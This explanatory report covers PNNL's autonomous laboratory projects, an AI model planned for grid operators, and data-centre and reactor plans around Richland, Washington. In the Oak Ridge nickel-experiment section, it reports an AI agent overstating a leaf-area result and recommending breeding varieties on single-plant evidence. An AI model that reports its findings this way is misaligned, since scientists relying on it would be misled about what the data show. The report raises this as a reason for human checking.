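AMP2 is PNNL's main contribution to the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), a network of four national laboratories within the Genesis Mission. PNNL and Lawrence Berkeley run the microbe research together, and Berkeley also contributes genetics and the design of new strains. Oak Ridge studies plants and Argonne studies proteins. Researchers in the network aim to repeatedly design, build and test organisms, using the results from each one to design the next.

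The laboratories' instruments produce data in incompatible formats. According to PNNL's *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI* (2026), a related project is building agents that convert raw data into a form other AI agents can use. A scientist could then ask a question in terms of one instrument's measurements and get an answer in terms of genes. Chris Oehmen, a technical lead at PNNL, gives the example of a microbe that needs to grow faster. A scientist working alone might find conditions that give rapid growth but fail after the slightest change. An agent with data from many experiments could look for fast, stable growth and recommend the experiment most likely to find it.

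PNNL reports one result from AMP2 so far. In its first two months, the platform identified "key biological pathways" for recovering critical minerals with microbes. PNNL does not name the pathways or say how much more mineral they might yield, so outsiders cannot yet judge the finding.

#### The nickel experiment at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge has published more detail. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza et al., 2026) describes a 40-day experiment on 360 plants of pennycress, a species that can draw nickel out of soil. Cameras photographed the plants day and night. Every hour the new images went to the Frontier supercomputer, where an AI model outlined each plant and other software measured its traits. Biologists could then ask questions in plain English, and an agent wrote and ran the code to answer them.

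Under the old method, a scientist spent about 12 hours on analysis and had results only after the experiment ended. The agent answered most questions about existing measurements in 3 to 10 seconds. Requests that needed new image processing took about five minutes for eight plants, or up to two hours when other users were waiting for the supercomputer. Rosendo and colleagues estimated that the agent cut analysis time roughly 600-fold overall. The biologists project that the system will at least double their productivity.

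On 3 May, a biologist asked the agent for plants whose leaf area had dropped by more than 30 per cent that day. It found five and suggested a watering failure. Technicians watered the plants, and four had recovered by the next morning. Without the agent, nobody would have analysed the images until the experiment was over.

Another answer shows why scientists still need to check the agent's work. The agent listed the five plants with the largest leaves and described the first, which had received a moderate dose of nickel, as "well above" the untreated plants. But two untreated plants on the same list had leaf areas within 3 per cent of the first plant's. The agent also recommended two varieties as promising for breeding, each on the evidence of a single plant in the list. Rosendo and colleagues measured how fast the agent answered but not how often it was right. People designed the experiment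 that the agent analysed, so OPAL's larger aim of having AI choose the next experiment has yet to be demonstrated.

#### Human checks and the new building

When reporters at the opening of AMP2 asked Wright about AI systems that make up information, he said he was not concerned, because science relies on data and rigorous methods. PNNL is more cautious in its own plans. Its Center for Robotics and Autonomy wants autonomy to "touch every experiment in five years", and the laboratory is spending more than $5 million a year on this. But the centre is building in checkpoints where a scientist confirms that an agent's actions or conclusions are sound before work continues.

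AutoLabs, a PNNL system for a chemistry robot called Big Kahuna, applies a similar check, looking for errors before it sends anything to the hardware, R&D World reports. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents turn the description into instructions for the robot, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

AMP2 is a prototype for the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC), a 30,800-square-foot extension to EMSL with about 17 times AMP2's floor space. DOE and PNNL broke ground on M2PC on 20 October 2026. It will hold more than 100 connected instruments and should open to outside users in fiscal year 2029, according to EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*. Ginkgo has a $47 million contract to build the automated platform, with 97 robots planned. Stiffler (2026) reports in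 *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access* that scientists will not be charged for access, but they will have to compete for it with research proposals. AMP2 opens to such proposals in 2027.

### ACMAS and the analysis of nuclear weapons materials

PNNL is also automating one of its oldest specialities, the study of uranium and plutonium. NNSA is modernising the country's nuclear weapons and wants faster ways to manufacture their parts. Before adopting a new process, it has to show that the resulting materials behave like those from the old one. PNNL leads the Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS) project to speed up that comparison.

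The team is giving AI agents control of scanning electron microscopes, which use an electron beam to show a material's fine structure. A large sample contains far more detail than anyone can record at high magnification, so somebody has to decide where to look. In ACMAS, the system takes images, analyses them, uses the results to decide which data to collect next, and repeats the process with little or no human help. Researchers can then spend their time on how the structure affects the material's performance.

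According to PNNL (2026), the laboratory had processed fewer than 10 samples of one of its most important uranium alloys in the previous three years. Aaron Luttman, the project's senior adviser, said that by the end of the project it intends to analyse 10 every three months, or 120 in three years, which is more than 12 times the old rate. He also said that the weapons programme needs analysis to be "orders-of-magnitude" faster, but a 12-fold gain is only slightly more than one order of magnitude.

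In February 2026, the PNNL team was still designing and installing the system and had not met the target. PNNL gave no completion date. The target also measures only speed. NNSA will need to know whether an agent finds the same flaws as an experienced analyst, especially rare flaws that it might miss when choosing where to look. PNNL could test this by having both examine the same samples.

### An AI model for grid operators

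The Genesis Mission's grid project is developing an AI platform for the operators who keep electricity supply and demand in balance. Operators now rely largely on experience and limited data, and the platform is meant to advise them as conditions change. The National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, leads the project, with Argonne and Oak Ridge as co-leads. PNNL is one of six supporting laboratories and describes itself as a "core technical contributor".

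The developers plan to train the model on records from grid control systems, past incidents, and stress tests. Some of the data is public and some belongs to companies. The stress tests could be especially valuable because serious failures are rare, so a model trained mainly on normal days would have few examples of the situations in which operators most need help.

For example, the model might help electricity market operators, who review data and can have as little as three hours to make important decisions, according to Marcelo Elizondo, a technical lead for PNNL's team. He hopes AI can support that review and also extract information about the power system's reliability. PNNL gives no figure for how much time the model would save.

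PNNL and the Colorado laboratory previously worked together on the National Transmission Planning Study, a multi-year project on the future of the country's high-voltage network. Researchers expect the Genesis work to make similar studies considerably faster. Planners can take weeks to check an AI result, but an operator with a three-hour deadline cannot, so the model would need to be more dependable for operators.

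Once the model is trained, grid operators will test how well it supports planning, forecasting and decision-making. Forecasts will be the easiest to score, because operators can compare them with what later happens on the grid. Advice is harder to judge, since nobody can see what a different decision would have led to. One solution would be to test the model on past emergencies that the developers kept out of the training data, and compare its advice with what operators did.

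## Land, electricity and data centres in Richland

PNNL runs its AI research partly on its own computers, including the edge systems beside its instruments, and partly in commercial data centres (buildings that house thousands of computers). The battery search and ALOHA both relied on such centres. The American Science Cloud should also give PNNL easier access to DOE supercomputers at other laboratories.

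PNNL can therefore work with very large AI models without a large data centre nearby. But Richland has empty industrial land and is close to a nuclear power station, and since 2025 both DOE and private companies have considered building data centres in the area.

### DOE's list of 16 sites

In April 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) asked companies whether they would build AI data centres, and power plants to supply them, on its land. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites, including PNNL. DOE wanted construction to start by the end of 2025 and the centres to open by the end of 2027. It planned to lease out the land and said it might require developers to pay all the costs, including any work on power lines.

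The City of Richland owned the 295 acres that DOE described at PNNL. DOE had transferred the land in 2015 on condition that it serve economic development. In the notice, DOE cited the area's skilled workers, low building costs, dry climate and low risk of natural disasters. For electricity, it mentioned hydropower, conventional nuclear power and the small modular reactors that local energy providers hoped to build. Small modular reactors are nuclear reactors small enough for factories to make many of the parts. DOE gave no figure for the power available in Richland, but for Argonne it described a site for a 1,000-megawatt data centre.

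On 24 July the Department of Energy (DOE) chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Its announcement, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), does not explain why DOE passed over the other 12 sites, though the Richland land would have been harder to offer because it belonged to the city. DOE said it was still evaluating additional sites, and Richland was already talking to a developer.

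### The Atlas Agro proposal

Atlas Agro is a Swiss company that wants to make nitrate fertiliser without carbon emissions. In March 2023 it agreed to buy 150 acres north of Richland from the Port of Benton, a local public agency, for a plant that would cost about $1 billion. The project stalled while the company waited for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA) to bring a power line to the area. Atlas Agro then proposed a data centre on nearby city land to help pay for the line.

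On 2 December 2025 the city council unanimously granted Atlas Agro an option on 275 acres for a non-refundable fee of $250,000. The plan is for five buildings of about 500,000 square feet each, at a total cost of $500 million, according to Visick (2025), *Richland OKs option agreement for Atlas Agro data center*. That is about $200 per square foot, compared with about $1,450 for Amazon's planned campus at Wallula Gap, south-east of the Tri-Cities, based on figures in Beaver (2026), *Amazon works to stem data center fears at Burbank open house*. Atlas Agro's $500 million therefore probably covers the buildings but not the computers inside them.

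The 275 acres are almost certainly the land that DOE had listed. Cary, in *‘Global race for AI dominance’ could start at Eastern WA nuclear site*, places DOE's 295 acres on Horn Rapids Road, just north of Framatome's nuclear fuel factory, and Visick gives the same location for the 275 acres. Neither explains the 20-acre difference. Deputy city manager Joe Schiessl told the council about Atlas Agro's interest on 25 March 2025, nearly two weeks before DOE's notice appeared, so DOE's list did not prompt the company's interest in Richland.

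If Atlas Agro buys the land, the city will receive just under $24 million, which it plans to put towards a police station. In April 2026 the council agreed to buy an empty seven-storey office building for $7.75 million and convert part of it into the station for another $42 million. The land sale would pay for nearly half of the total. If the sale falls through, the city will borrow more, Schiessl said in Visick (2026), *Richland moves to buy long vacant $7.75M building for police station*. The council therefore has a financial reason to approve the sale, which it has yet to decide on.

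### The power line

On 16 June 2026 the council approved a $51.3 million agreement with Atlas Agro and BPA for the next stage of the power line. A previous $6.2 million agreement had covered the first 5 per cent of the engineering. The new one takes the design to 30 per cent and pays for the materials with the longest delivery times, for the line and a new substation called Triton.

Atlas Agro pays for everything in advance. If it pulls out, the work stops and the city loses nothing, according to *$51.3M deal advances Atlas Agro’s fertilizer plant, data center plans* (Visick, 2026). Council members also argued that a large power connection would be useful to any industry that settled on the site. But the $51.3 million does not cover building the line, so another company would benefit only if somebody paid to finish it.

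Clint Whitney, the city's energy services director, said that materials ordered that day would not arrive until 2029. He did not say why, but the cause is probably the worldwide queue for large transformers and high-voltage switches, which manufacturers build to order. Atlas Agro had hoped to start construction in 2027 and could therefore finish some buildings well before the line can power them. DOE's target of opening data centres by the end of 2027 would also have been unrealistic here, at least for a centre that depended on this line.

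BPA would own the line, but Atlas Agro could not use it to draw power from BPA or the federal dams. Whitney said only that there are restrictions on power for large loads. He was probably referring to a rule in the Northwest Power Act of 1980, which stops a single big customer from using up the cheap hydropower that the region's utilities share. The rule applies to any new load that grows by 10 average megawatts or more within 12 months. (An average megawatt is one megawatt supplied continuously for a year.) For such a load, a local utility has to pay a rate based on the cost of new power sources instead of BPA's lowest rate, so utilities and their large customers usually look for power elsewhere. Atlas Agro would find the supplier, and Richland's city-owned utility would deliver the electricity.

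### The arguments in Richland

Supporters point out that, besides the sale price, the city would collect sales tax on the construction, annual property tax and a tax on the electricity supply. The project should create 100 jobs, according to Visick. Dan Holmes, Atlas Agro's president for North America, told the council that sharing the cost of power and utilities with a data centre would make the fertiliser plant less risky and get it running sooner.

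Karl Dye, head of the Tri-City Development Council (TRIDEC), a local business development group, argued that an AI data centre would fit the Genesis Mission, but Visick mentions no arrangement for PNNL to use the centre's computers. Without one, the centre would be close to the laboratory but would do little else for the mission.

Sixteen people spoke against data centres at the council's June meeting. They worried about water, electricity bills and long-term health, and one speaker compared the danger with Hanford's. They also distrusted a company that had never built anything. One said Atlas Agro was promising fewer than 50 permanent jobs, half the number reported in December. An online petition, *Stop the Data Center Expansion in Richland & West Richland!*, urges the council to cancel the deal before the sale becomes final.

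Even with 100 jobs, the data centre would provide only about one job for every three acres. In 2011 TRIDEC asked DOE for 1,341 acres of the Hanford site. While seeking the transfer, it said the land could support 2,400 to 3,500 jobs, or roughly two per acre. In 2025 the city was also considering selling 425 acres just to the north for a nuclear fuel project with 1,000 workers, according to Cary.

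Whitney replied that electricity rates would not rise for Richland's customers. He also said that the June agreement covered only the line and did not commit the city to a data centre, and that the wait until 2029 left plenty of time for discussion. His answer on rates is convincing for the line and Atlas Agro's own supply, because the company would pay for both. It is less certain to hold if many data centres competed for power in the region and raised the price of any extra electricity Richland needed to buy. Visick reports no reply from the city on water.

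### Amazon's plans at West Richland and Wallula Gap

Amazon is planning two larger campuses nearby, which would be its first data centres in Washington State, according to Stiffler (2026). The table compares them with Atlas Agro's proposal.

| | Atlas Agro, Richland | Amazon, West Richland | Amazon, Wallula Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 275 acres | about 1,000 acres | about 554 acres |
| Land price | just under $24 million | $263.7 million | $36 million |
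| Price per acre | about $87,000 | about $264,000 | $65,000 |
| Planned buildings | 5 | up to 21 | 16, in four phases |
| Latest reported stage | option to buy | no permit application | county reviewing an application for 3 buildings |

West Richland is a separate city next to Richland. In 2025 its council granted a request from the landowner Frank Tiegs LLC to change the zoning rules to allow data centres. The Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business reported that Eric Mendenhall, the city's economic development director, had written to the planning commission that data centres bring daytime jobs and could lower residents' taxes.

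In July 2026 about 1,000 acres of the company's farmland were sold twice in six days, first for $82.7 million and then for more than three times as much, according to Visick's *Development company acquires 1,000 acres in West Richland* (2026). Mendenhall announced in September that the buyer was Trammell Crow, a Dallas property developer. On 2 November Amazon confirmed to the city that it was behind the purchase. The first three buildings could create up to 150 full-time jobs, according to KIRO 7's *AWS emerges as buyer behind $264M West Richland data center land deal* (2026).

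Mendenhall had promised a "significant public process" if anyone applied to build a data centre. But at Amazon's open house on 19 November, he put the chance of the project going ahead at about 99 per cent and indicated that only Amazon could stop it. In *Three Big Questions About the Amazon Data Center in West Richland*, the local radio station 98.3 The KEY asks how much influence residents still have. Mendenhall's estimate seems high for a project whose power supply looked uncertain a year ago. In Visick (2025), *Company eyes West Richland for future data center*, Troy Berglund of Benton Rural Electric Association, the cooperative that supplies West Richland, called power the biggest hurdle. BPA would have to study whether its network had room for a data centre and design the lines to connect it.

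Wallula Gap is further along. The Port of Walla Walla first dealt with Advance Phase LLC, and in February 2026 it approved an enlarged sale to Amazon as that company's successor (Elkhorn Media Group, *Port of Walla Walla approves $36M land sale to Amazon*, 2026). By 1 September Walla Walla County had accepted Amazon's application for the three buildings as complete, which means only that the county has enough information to continue its review (Elkhorn Media Group, *Amazon’s proposed data center application deemed complete by Walla Walla County*, 2026). Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law organisation, submitted comments for two opposition groups that call the project "secretive".

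Amazon says that the Wallula Gap centre would need water during 6 per cent of the year, or about 22 days, and would use a quarter of the water that farming the same land requires. An Amazon representative told 98.3 The KEY that at West Richland the company would use evaporative cooling, in which some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain some of it from time to time and dispose of it safely. In eastern Oregon, Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million to settle claims that its data centres had contributed to nitrate pollution in groundwater. It denied wrongdoing, and the settlement did not establish that Amazon had caused the pollution.

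### Calls for a moratorium

The Facebook group Tri-Cities Data Center Watch, which had more than 3,000 members by September 2026, encourages people to ask their city councils for a moratorium on approving data centres. In October, more than 400 people at 19 locations called for a statewide one, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Amazon’s Walla Walla data center plan sparks tension between protesters, local officials* (2026).

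Elsewhere in the state, on 22 June, the Spokane City Council (2026) stopped accepting and processing building permit applications for new data centres for one year. Seattle also adopted a temporary freeze while it studies their effects (Seattle City Council, *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*). Across the country, more than 54 cities and counties had adopted moratoriums by May, according to a count by the research group Good Jobs First, cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

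On 9 November dozens of residents asked Walla Walla County's commissioners for a one-year moratorium on data centres. The commissioners indicated that Amazon's project would proceed under existing zoning while the state environmental review continued, according to Focal News' *Walla Walla Residents Press Commissioners for Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Neither the county nor the cities of Richland and West Richland appear to have adopted a moratorium by early December. In Richland, a one-year pause might not delay Atlas Agro much, since the materials for its power line are not due until 2029.

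### The Cascade reactors and regional power supply

Amazon is also helping to develop a power plant near Richland, called the Cascade project, with the nuclear company X-energy and Energy Northwest, a public power agency based in the city. They plan to build four small modular reactors near the Columbia Generating Station, the region's existing nuclear plant. Each would produce 80 megawatts, for a total of 320. Energy Northwest could later expand the plant to 12 reactors and 960 megawatts. X-energy's design uses helium gas instead of water to carry heat away from the fuel, which is sealed in graphite balls about the size of billiard balls.

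Energy Northwest needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, to build and run the reactors. In October 2025 Amazon expected construction to begin by the end of the decade and the reactors to start operating in the 2030s. Any data centre that opens before then will need another source of power.

Amazon has first right to the electricity from the four initial reactors, according to Beaver. When the partners announced their agreement in 2024, they said that power from any additional reactors would be available to Amazon and utilities in the Northwest. Local households and businesses could therefore benefit directly if the project expands, but they have no guaranteed share of the first 320 megawatts.

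Regional electricity demand could grow by much more than Cascade could supply. Data centres and chip factories may add 2,200 to 4,800 average megawatts of demand in the Pacific Northwest by 2030, according to a forecast in OPB's *Should Washington’s data centers generate their own clean energy* (2025). Seattle uses about 1,000 average megawatts, slightly more than all 12 Cascade reactors could supply running at full power all year.

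In Klickitat County, further down the Columbia, developers have asked BPA and the local utility for up to 5,655.5 megawatts, according to News From The States' *Rural Klickitat County faces surge in data center proposals* (2026). They may never build all the projects, but the requests show how much competition Atlas Agro could face for electricity. DOE suggested in its 2025 notice that small modular reactors could help power a data centre on the Richland land. Amazon has the first right to buy power from the first four reactors, so Atlas Agro cannot count on them for its supply.
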